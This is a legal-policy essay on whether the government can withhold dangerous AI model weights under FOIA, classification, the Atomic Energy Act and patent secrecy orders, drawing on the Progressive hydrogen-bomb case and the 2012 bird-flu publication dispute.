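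The EPA replied that releasing the core model would reveal which analytical tools the agency had considered adding. Its example was a module for predicting how buyers respond to changes in fuel economy and price. But the last public version of OMEGA already contained that module, and the spreadsheets that the EPA had given NRDC included the module's on/off switch, set to off. Lynch sent the case back with directions to enter judgment for NRDC.

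Lynch wrote that other programs might still qualify for the privilege, since algorithms can reflect policy judgments. He distinguished a 1993 case in which a scientist had kept rewriting her software as her hypotheses changed, and a 2009 case about a model still in development. He did not decide whether the EPA could have separated out parts of the machine code, or whether release would have caused foreseeable harm. He also did not decide NRDC's argument that a program is not a "memorandum" or "letter" at all, which would put every program outside Exemption 5.

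OMEGA's programmers kept their assumptions separate from the model's calculations. Training mixes the two, because the developers' choice of examples and rewards shapes every weight. An agency could therefore argue that its judgments are inseparable from the weights. It would still have to explain how an outsider could recover an official's advice from them, which seems very hard to do for a model trained on public code. The argument is stronger if the agency trained the model on internal emails, since models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

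### The exemptions applied to each version

Weights borrowed from a developer are the easiest to withhold. Exemption 4 protects commercial information that a company customarily keeps private, at least when the government has promised to keep it private too, and a closed-weight developer can usually show both. If the company lent the model under a cooperative research agreement, a standard contract between federal laboratories and outside partners, a statute also protects the trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains through it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists that statute among those that courts have accepted under Exemption 3. Both protections would end if the developer published the model, even if the model was very good at finding flaws.

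The exemptions matter for a university grantee's weights only if the agency took a copy. Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, may then apply, particularly if the university hopes to license the model. But a university that has promised to publish its work will struggle to show that the work is confidential.

The agency's own model has the weakest protection, although the agency may know more about its dangers than about any other model's. Exemption 4 covers information obtained from a "person", which does not include the federal government. Exemption 5 probably fails once the model is finished and in use, for Lynch's reasons. The agency would have relied on High 2 before *Milner* eliminated it.

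Exemption 7 would help some agencies withhold the weights. The FBI could call the model an investigative technique under 7(E), and Kavanaugh's broad view of law enforcement would let an agency that guards federal networks argue that it built the model to prevent crime. But 7(F) requires danger to somebody's life or physical safety. An attack on a hospital's computers can kill patients, but most break-ins lead to a loss of money or privacy. Under Gleeson's reading, the agency would also have to identify the people at risk, which it could not do for a model that can find flaws in almost any software.

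Whether Exemption 3 covers model weights depends on which agency built the model. The National Security Agency has a statute that lets it withhold almost anything about its activities. The Defense Department can use 10 U.S.C. 130 if the weights count as export-controlled military or space data. Civilian agencies have no comparable statute for dangerous software.

This leaves a gap for an unclassified model that a civilian agency built for a purpose other than law enforcement. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, might train one to check the software in its hospitals. If someone requested the model, the department's best option would be to have it classified because it reveals infrastructure vulnerabilities, and then withhold it under Exemption 1. That would probably work, but staff without security clearances could no longer use the model, and the department could not easily share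 it with other hospitals. Breyer raised the same objection to classification in *Milner*.

The gap may be narrower in practice because most agencies would start from an existing model and train it further, rather than train one from scratch. If the existing model had open weights, much of the dangerous ability would already be public, and the request would matter only for what the agency had added. If it was a company's closed model, the new weights would contain the company's secrets, and Exemption 4 might apply after all.

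### The duty to share government AI code

Agencies also have a duty to share some of their models with the rest of the government without waiting for a request. OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires them to share custom-developed code, "including models and model weights". The duty covers code that an agency wrote or bought, as long as the AI application is in active use.

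Agencies must also, "where practicable", release AI code as open-source software and maintain it in a public repository. The sentence that sets out this duty does not mention weights, but the sentence before it treats them as a kind of code. The natural reading is that agencies must publish weights too, though an agency that preferred not to could dispute that reading.

Four exceptions apply to both duties:

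- A law or regulation restricts sharing. The examples are patent and intellectual property law, export rules and the rules on classified information.
- Sharing would create an "identifiable risk" to national security, the confidentiality of government information, individual privacy, "or the rights or safety of the public".
- A contract prevents the agency from sharing.
- Sharing would create an identifiable risk to the agency's mission, programs or operations, or to the "stability, security, or integrity" of its systems or personnel.

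The second exception lets an agency withhold information solely because releasing it would be hazardous, which FOIA does not. It covers danger to the public in general, so the agency does not need to show a law enforcement purpose or a threat to anyone's life. However, an "identifiable" risk is easy to show, and the agency does not have to weigh that risk against the benefits of release or consider what attackers could already download elsewhere.

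Vought addressed the memorandum to executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators. It does not cover AI in national security systems or government-owned laboratories run by contractors, including those that do national defense research. These exclusions cover many of the places where the government would probably build a model for finding software flaws. The memorandum states that it creates no rights for the public, so nobody can sue an agency for failing to publish.

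An exception in the OMB memorandum does not exempt a model from FOIA, because OMB cannot add an exemption to a statute. If Veterans Affairs decided under the second exception that its model was too dangerous to publish, it would comply with the memorandum but would still need one of FOIA's nine exemptions to refuse a request. If the weights are shared, each agency that receives a copy may then hold an agency record of its own, and a requester can choose which agency to ask.

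### The suit over the White House's testing rules

The most prominent FOIA dispute about AI so far concerns the government's rules for handling companies' models rather than the weights themselves. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to create a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to such a model before releasing it. The framework would also let chosen "trusted partners" use the model early. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order creates no mandatory licensing.

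The order also led to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. The White House announced it on 14 July without naming the participating companies or disclosing the terms on which they joined.

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. The official said being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which quotes an Axios report. The next day Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) gave two defences of the secrecy: national security, and that the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the Daily Signal that there might be good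 reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sent FOIA requests to four agencies on 7 August. It asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the legal authority for both programs, but not for the classified benchmarks. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, answered that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The group sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the order classified only the benchmarking, and that officials had in any case shown the framework to private companies.

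The White House science office made its first release within two weeks, producing 132 pages, almost all of them redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) reported finding little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

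The refusal came on 30 October, in a letter and a Vaughn index that Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes in detail. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

| Record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
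| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June to September 2026 | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

The Exemption 5 claim for the draft order looks strong. The document is a draft that includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and Exemption 5 exists to protect such papers. Oddly, however, the government offered a draft written before the order as its record of the legal authority for both programs.

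The framework is a harder case for the government. Exemption 1 requires proper classification, and in August an official described the document as unclassified. Someone may have classified it later, or the official may have been speaking loosely. A judge will probably want to know who classified the framework and when, and how officials shared it with companies. According to the letter, the government also could not reasonably separate any part for release. That is hard to accept for all seven pages, because the published order already describes the 30-day access period and the trusted partners. Some of the framework's critics would tolerate a partial release. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it but accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

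The argument for Exemption 5 has a similar weakness. The deliberative process privilege protects discussion before a decision, but the White House had called the framework complete. The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge in Washington refused to apply that privilege to an unclassified presidential directive on global development that officials had circulated widely within the government. Officials went further with the AI framework by showing it to companies outside the government.

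The Exemption 3 claim relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which keeps secret the threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government. The act is not on the Justice Department's July 2026 list of statutes that courts have accepted under Exemption 3, though the list omits statutes that no court has yet considered. The act suits a report of a software flaw sent to GOLD EAGLE much better than it suits procedures that the government wrote itself. The trusted-partner messages are a harder case, because the government says it derived the names from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. That is a reasonable basis for Exemption 4, although the government itself decided which partners to clear.

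The executive order refers to "access" to a model, which could mean a copy of the weights on a government computer or an account on the developer's servers. Under *Tax Analysts* and *Forsham*, only the copy could become an agency record. The suit matters for weights because the seven withheld pages may well show which of the two the government receives.

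## Nuclear secrecy, classification and patents

FOIA's Exemption 1 protects information that is already classified. For most subjects, the power to classify comes from the president. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows an official with classification authority to classify information only if it falls under a listed subject and its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The government must also own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government.

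The condition about ownership and control leaves out most private research. If a chemist at a private company discovered a new nerve agent, officials could not classify her notes unless the company had done the work for the government.

Congress made a different rule for nuclear information in the Atomic Energy Act, which it passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is secret from the start, whoever owns it, without anyone deciding to classify it. It stays in the category until officials declassify or remove it. The act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that this will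 injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The government can also ask a court to forbid the disclosure in advance.

### The SILEX process

Officials have rarely used this power against private inventions. The best-documented example is SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if enriched further, a bomb.

The Australian company Silex Systems began developing the SILEX process in 1992, and USEC, an American enrichment company, bought rights to develop it further in 1996. In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified parts of it as privately generated Restricted Data. The notice is very short and does not identify the parts. An official told Secrecy News that the classification process had been "non-adversarial"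 and that the owners would not contest the decision. They had some reason to accept it, since secrecy also kept rivals from learning how the technology worked. Without a challenge, no court considered whether the government could have imposed the same secrecy on an unwilling inventor.

The department had to publish the notice under a rule it adopted in 1998, after public interest groups criticised the idea of privately generated Restricted Data. The rule allowed only the secretary or deputy secretary to classify such information, and required them to do so in writing and tell the public.

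The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* calls SILEX "the rarest of birds" in classification policy, but it is not unique. Secrecy News corrected a statement that it was after the department's classification director recalled a similar laser technology and a former director remembered some fusion research by a private company in the early 1970s. The director also pointed to a 1972 notice in which the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear program, instructed anyone working on isotope separation to report a process once they had demonstrated it. Until then, researchers could generally work on new methods in the open, and the government decided what to keep secret only after it had evidence that an invention worked.

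### The Progressive's hydrogen bomb article

The main court test of the government's power over private authors came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had used public sources to piece together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. He wrote it for The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy did not make the country safe and that it kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

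On 27 February the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Two officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. The department offered to help rewrite those passages so that the magazine could publish the rest. The magazine refused, and its lawyer said it would publish the article unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued on 8 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren granted a temporary order the next day and a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

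The government accepted that some of the information was already public, but argued that it could classify such information if it had been collected and combined in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. It also argued that the article contained core information that nobody had published. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore that the manuscript described the essential design of the weapon and that the public literature did not. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same material, and that other countries already had it or could get it.

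Warren began from the rule that courts presume a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, to be unconstitutional. The leading precedent was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two of the justices would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren thought the government had met even this standard, and he distinguished the earlier case on three grounds. The Pentagon Papers described events at least three years old. The government had given no convincing reason why publishing them would do more than embarrass it. And it had no specific statute to rely on, whereas the Atomic Energy Act expressly prohibits disclosing Restricted Data.

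In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren compared a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb to reports of troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had suggested in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that a government could stop. He doubted that the article was a "do-it yourself" guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and get the weapon sooner.

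Warren then compared the consequences of ruling wrongly for either side. Wrongly blocking publication would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, in a way he believed no American court had done before, while wrongly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He reasoned that a later court could correct a mistake about free speech but could not reverse any deaths.

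Judge Warren's comparison has a serious weakness: he weighed a certain loss of liberty against the worst possible result of publication without asking how likely that result was. By his own account, the harm would occur only if a foreign government obtained the article, built the necessary industry and finished its bomb earlier than it otherwise would have. That harm would be grave, but it is hard to call it direct or immediate. If judges considered only the worst possible results, the government could win almost any dispute about a sufficiently terrible weapon.

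Warren would have preferred a settlement. The Federation of American Scientists had warned him in a brief that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, could raise the same conflict, and that a courtroom was a poor place to resolve it. He offered the parties a mediation panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer. They did not agree, and he issued the injunction the same day.

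### How the case ended

The injunction soon became harder to defend. The magazine's side learned that two government reports on hydrogen bombs had been on open shelves in the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. The government admitted that one report revealed all three concepts it called the essential secret. Journalists had also started looking for the secret themselves. Knoll told MPR (1979), a Minnesota radio network, that The Milwaukee Sentinel had sent a reporter to search public libraries. The injunction also barred Knoll from confirming or denying what others printed.

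In June Warren refused to lift the injunction. He found the press articles too vague and speculative to match Morland's, and held that the mistake at Los Alamos had not put the reports in the public domain. He quoted a 1975 appeals court ruling that classified information becomes public only through official disclosure. But officials had disclosed these reports, albeit by mistake, so the ruling supported him less than he suggested. He had better support from the cases he cited that allow the government to stop further releases after an earlier one.

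In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that discussed much of the same material as the article. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive published the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The appeals court never ruled on the injunction. Warren's opinion therefore binds no other judge, and it remains unsettled whether the Constitution allows the government to forbid private people to publish Restricted Data that they worked out for themselves.

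Critics of the injunction had a good factual argument. Experts quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* said the basic concept took up only eleven lines of the manuscript. They thought an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could derive it from public documents. If Morland, a freelance writer, could do it, a government with a weapons program probably could too. The lawsuit also created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it showed everyone that Morland had found something important and encouraged others to look for it.

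The government's best argument was that assembling public facts still takes time and skill. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb in 1979, more than 25 years after the first American test. An accurate account could have saved a sixth country some years of work, and even a temporary delay may be valuable. But this argument justifies secrecy only while few people know how the bomb works, and the suit itself helped to shorten that period.

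### An environmental statement that nobody could read

Nuclear secrecy can also conflict with the disclosure requirements of the National Environmental Policy Act. The Act requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, and to make the statement public, subject to FOIA.

In the late 1970s the Navy built 48 earth-covered magazines at West Loch on Oahu, Hawaii. They could hold nuclear weapons, but the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that they did. In a short environmental assessment, the Navy had found no significant effect, so it did not prepare a full environmental impact statement. A local peace group sued, complaining that the Navy had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident at a site near three air facilities.

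The federal appeals court for the western states accepted that the Atomic Energy Act forbade the Navy to reveal whether the weapons were there, but still required a statement about the environmental consequences (ELR, *Catholic Action of Haw./Peace Educ. Project v. Brown*, 1980). The Navy could discuss the storage of hypothetical weapons without admitting that it had any.

The Supreme Court reversed this ruling in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). Justice Rehnquist called the hypothetical statement "a creature of judicial cloth, not legislative cloth". Congress had made publication subject to FOIA, and FOIA's Exemption 1 protected the information from disclosure. But Rehnquist separated the duty to prepare a statement from the duty to publish it. If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it would have to study the environmental effects for its own use, even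 if the public could never see the result. Building magazines that could hold such weapons did not trigger this duty.

The peace group could not find out whether the Navy had complied, because a trial would have revealed whether the Navy planned to store the weapons there. Compliance therefore depended on the Navy's good faith. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but put more weight on partial disclosure. He pointed to defence regulations that required officials to put classified material in annexes where feasible, so that they could publish the rest.

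Legislators could use the same division for AI by requiring a developer to write a complete risk assessment, including the dangerous details, and publish only a redacted version. This would work better than it did at West Loch if a regulator with security clearances could read the whole document.

### How a secrecy order suspends the patent bargain

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in exchange for telling the public how the invention works. The description must be detailed enough for a person with ordinary skill in the field to make and use the invention, which can be a good reason not to publish it if the invention is a weapon. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, explains that the United States introduced secrecy orders for patents during the First World War, revived them during the Second, and made them permanent through the Invention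 Secrecy Act of 1951.

The Patent Office screens applications against a list of sensitive technologies and sends those of concern to a defence agency or another agency with authority over the subject. If that agency decides that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the office must impose a secrecy order. The current list is classified. The 1971 version, which the Federation of American Scientists obtained through FOIA, included solar generators and inflatable rafts as well as chemical warfare agents, so an inventor may have little warning of a secrecy order.

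A secrecy order delays the patent and bars the inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention from disclosing it. Violators risk a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. According to the Federal Register (2025), an order lasts one year. The agency can have it renewed each year, without limit in peacetime. The inventor can petition the Patent Office to lift the order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks such a petition is unlikely to succeed when the inventor does not know what caused the concern.

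The inventor can also seek compensation from the agency that requested the order, and sue if the two cannot agree on an amount. In 1980 a House committee called this right "more illusory than real". It is hard to prove what an invention would have earned if nobody could sell it or even describe it to a buyer. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued over two secrecy orders in 2014. The government lifted the orders and paid them $63,000 before a court ruled on their constitutional claims.

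Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, gives the Patent Office's figures:

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted | In force at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

The latest available count is 6,543 secrecy orders in force, with 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025. This count comes from a speaker in *Your patent sucks*, a video about the system, so it is less reliable than the official figures. Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. The Navy and Air Force requested most of the new orders in 2024.

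The secrecy order system works only if the government sees an invention before the public does, because an order cannot undo a public disclosure. Nestor argues that a patent reform that took effect in 2013 made it less likely that the government would see inventions first, because it widened the exceptions that let inventors publish before filing and still obtain a patent.

### Ordinary classification and private models

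Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They therefore cannot classify the weights of a model that a company trains for itself, with its own money and on its own computers, however dangerous the weights are. They could classify the weights of a model that an agency trained itself or hired a company to train.

Lending the government a copy for testing probably does not change whether the company's own weights can be classified. The classification order defines control as the power of the agency that originated information to regulate access to it, and an agency that borrows a model did not originate it. But officials can classify their own test methods and findings. Executive Order 14409, for example, calls for a classified process to decide which models need special attention. The government could therefore have secret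 evidence that a model was dangerous while classification law left the developer free to publish the weights.

### When a model could contain Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act could apply to a privately owned AI model, because information can be Restricted Data even if the government does not own it. The Department of Energy's nuclear classification rules, *10 C.F.R. Part 1045*, have defined a document to include a product that "contains or reveals information, regardless of its physical form". A file of model weights could fit that definition.

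The clearest case is a model that a weapons laboratory trains on secret documents. Models sometimes reproduce their training data, so the laboratory would have to protect the weights as carefully as the documents. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, is preparing for classified AI work. It asked AI developers and others for ideas about classified models and training data, with answers due in January 2026. That June, it announced a cloud system, set up with Amazon Web Services, that can process secret Restricted Data and will host the agency's first projects under the government's Genesis Mission for AI (NNSA 2026).

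A private model trained only on public text is a harder case. Suppose it could combine what it had learned into a working weapon design, much as Morland combined his sources. Under the government's theory in 1979, that design could be Restricted Data even if some of the facts in it were public. It is less clear that the weights would be Restricted Data before anyone had asked the model for a design. Weights that give a model general skill in physics are similar to the knowledge of a physicist who may be able to design a weapon but has not memorized a secret design. But if a short request reliably produced a complete design, a court might well decide that the weights contained it.

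A developer may be unable to tell which of its model's answers are secret, because the people who know cannot freely explain. The National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have tried to address this problem. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency had been testing Claude since April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

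After a year of testing, the agency gave the company a list of warning signs, classified at a level that allowed the company's staff to use it. According to Anthropic, they turned the list into a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. In a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, it detected 94.8 percent of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. It made more mistakes on real conversations, such as flagging some that were only about news from the Middle East. Anthropic found that it could correct these mistakes by reviewing several flagged conversations together.

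This arrangement is a sensible way to share the substance of a secret without handing over the secret. But the classifier checks conversations and does not change the weights, so anyone who downloaded an open-weight model could run it without the classifier. The arrangement is also voluntary and depends on good relations with the government. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the dispute could affect the NNSA.

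If the NNSA privately warned a developer that its model could reveal a secret weapon design, the developer would find it hard to deny that it had reason to expect harm from releasing the weights. The government could then threaten prosecution or seek an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act. Without a warning, the government would have much more trouble proving what the developer knew.

Nuclear weapons may also be the area where such a rule is least needed. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) argues that physical barriers and established security limit the added nuclear risk from AI, unlike in biology and cybersecurity. The forum represents leading AI companies, which have an interest in that conclusion, but Warren made a similar point about the industry needed to build a hydrogen bomb. The born-secret rule does not cover dangerous viruses or attack software,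 where a capable model might give its user more direct help.

### Secrecy orders on AI inventions

A secrecy order would cover few model weights, because the government can impose one only after someone applies for a patent. A company might apply to patent a new training method, but it could describe the method without disclosing the weights. Companies that want exclusive use of their weights can keep them secret.

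If the company received a secrecy order, it might have to withhold more than its patent application. An order can cover unpublished details of the invention, so the government could argue that releasing the weights would reveal the method behind them. The strength of that argument might depend on how much an expert could learn from the weights. A company that expected an order could avoid the process by not applying for a patent. An order would also protect little if the company had already released its model.

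### Making dangerous weights secret from creation

Congress could pass a law that treated dangerous weights like Restricted Data, but it would first have to define which weights are dangerous. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easy to apply, although it would cover some harmless models and miss some small dangerous ones. A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the hazard better. However, no one could test a model until it was trained, and the results might change with better prompts or tools.

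This makes secrecy from the moment of creation impractical. The 1972 notice on isotope separation suggests a better approach, in which developers could work without special restrictions until their tests showed a listed capability. They would then report it and keep the weights secret while the government reviewed them. The law would have to require testing during training as well as at the end, because somebody could steal an unfinished model.

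A secrecy law for model weights would have to cover modified copies and specify what happens when a similar model is already public. A rule that copied the clearance requirements for Restricted Data could shut many foreign researchers out of their own projects. The law would also need a way to end the secrecy, for example once defenders had fixed the software flaws that a model could exploit.

Judges would then have to decide whether the law was constitutional. Courts have faced the question of whether publishing ordinary computer code counts as speech. If publishing weights does, a ban on it would be a prior restraint. A specific statute would help the government, as it did in Warren's court, but could not override the First Amendment. The government would need evidence about the particular model and how much it added to what people could already download. It might have a stronger case against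 a model that could carry out a destructive cyberattack with little human help than it had against Morland's article, because the user would not need to build a weapons industry first.

A developer could also claim that the government had taken its property and owed it compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The claim might fail, since courts often allow governments to restrict dangerous uses of property without paying the owner. But a total ban on selling or sharing a model would restrict the developer more than most safety rules do, and the developer of an expensive model would have good reason to sue.

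## The bird flu papers and the publication duties of funded research

No American statute makes research on dangerous viruses secret from the moment it is created, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapon designs. In 2011, two papers on bird flu alarmed US officials, who asked the authors and the journals to leave out the details. The US government had paid for the research, and its general policy was that scientists should publish publicly funded results. Officials began to doubt this policy only after the scientists had finished the experiments and written the papers.

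### The ferret experiments

The H5N1 strain of bird flu began infecting people in 1997. Human infections are rare, but by February 2013 the strain had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. It does not pass easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it ever could. In 2006 a panel convened by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, recommended experiments to find out. The NIH then paid for several projects, including those led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

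Both groups altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers use ferrets as a stand-in for people because the disease is similar in both. Kawaoka combined part of the bird virus with a human flu virus, and the hybrid did not kill the ferrets. Fouchier worked directly from the bird virus, an approach that many scientists considered riskier. His virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air either, although many people believed it had.

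The results suggested that H5N1 could cause a human pandemic naturally, so governments had good reason to want them. They also made it easier for a capable laboratory to make such a virus deliberately. Robert Webster, a virologist on the 2006 panel, said the panel had paid close attention to laboratory safety but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a reprint from Nature. The NIH recognised the problem only when the groups submitted their papers, Fouchier's to the American journal Science and Kawaoka's to the British journal Nature.

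### The board's change of mind

The government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts in science, law and security. In 2005 the board had reviewed research on the 1918 flu virus and recommended publishing it in full. This time its members unanimously opposed full publication. In November 2011 a majority recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods and mutations, and giving the withheld details only to scientists and health officials who needed them.

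The board could only advise. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the NIH, accepted the recommendation and sent it to the authors and journals in December, calling it "non-binding". The department had no authority over publishers, and an earlier attempt to discourage a journal from printing a worrying paper had failed. Science and Nature delayed publication voluntarily. According to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), the journals' editors would consider leaving out data only if the government found a way to share it with the relevant researchers.

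In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers paused this kind of experiment. The next month the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the papers, including both lead authors. The group preferred full publication, after a delay to explain the research to the public and review laboratory safety.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to read revised versions and question the authors. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term and could help health agencies watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's data would be immediately useful to an attacker, and doubted that existing surveillance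 could detect a dangerous strain in time for the data to help. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the findings, which include both views.

One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that the organisers had designed the meeting to produce this result. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reported his objection that most of the invited experts did similar research themselves. At a Senate hearing that April, recorded in the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), the board's acting chair, Paul Keim, agreed that the witness list was biased but said that the members were used to questioning other scientists' claims. He was less confident about a classified briefing from intelligence officials, which members "pretty much had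 to take" on faith. Many came away thinking that full publication would add little risk and that holding the papers back would damage relations with other countries.

The health secretary and the NIH director accepted the new advice on 20 April. Nature published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence.

The second vote is weak evidence that the first was mistaken. By March, officials had told the members that selective sharing was not feasible, so the members understood that they could recommend only full publication or none. Keim and several colleagues later said they would still have preferred publication with controlled access to some of the data.

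### Why selective sharing failed

The November plan depended on a system for giving the full papers to vetted people, but no such system existed. The board had recommended in 2007 that the government develop ways of communicating sensitive research, including restricted publication, but the government had made little progress. In March 2012 officials told the board that they were still looking for a suitable system.

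The practical difficulties are the best documented. Erasmus Medical Center said that confidentiality was "almost impossible" when hundreds of researchers and governments needed the data, according to WHQR (2011). The participants in Geneva did not see how to deliver the details securely to so many scattered groups, or who would decide which groups qualified. Some said that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing parts because the methods were not new. The group concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers, given how urgently health agencies needed the results, but that a sharing system might be worth building for later cases.

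Export rules made the plan harder to carry out. Basic research results are normally exempt from export control as long as the researchers share them openly. The two groups lost that exemption when they agreed to limit access, as GBH (2012) explained in a report from NPR. Officials needed American and Dutch licences before the foreign experts at the March meeting could read the revised papers, and the experts had to return their copies afterwards. Officials did obtain those licences, so CTV News seems to have overstated the problem when it reported that export laws would have made it impossible to share the data from redacted papers. But getting licences for hundreds of recipients in many countries would have been slow, and the case for sharing the details depended on doing it quickly.

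There is much less evidence about freedom of information law. According to Scientific American, the NIH director, Francis Collins, told the board in March that export-control rules and "freedom-of-information laws in other countries" ruled out a quick system for selective release. A foreign health ministry that received the details might have had to give them to anyone who asked. The official documents are less specific. The WHO's report mentions the complexity of "international and national legislation", and the board's findings mention unspecified legal issues. The Congressional Research Service did not list freedom of information among the obstacles to limited access.

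None of these sources cites the American FOIA as a cause. It could have created a problem, because full papers held by a federal agency for distribution would probably have been agency records, but there is no good evidence that the 2012 outcome turned on this concern.

Diplomacy probably mattered more. Countries where H5N1 was circulating had recently agreed, after years of negotiation, to provide virus samples in return for a share of the benefits of research. Some of them might have seen redaction as a breach of that agreement and stopped sending samples. Keim told the senators that the intelligence briefing, which covered these political risks, had "a great effect" on the members' decisions.

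The plan failed mainly because nobody had built the system beforehand. Export law made it hard to build one in four months, and the diplomatic risk gave officials a reason to stop trying. Freedom of information law was at most a supporting reason.

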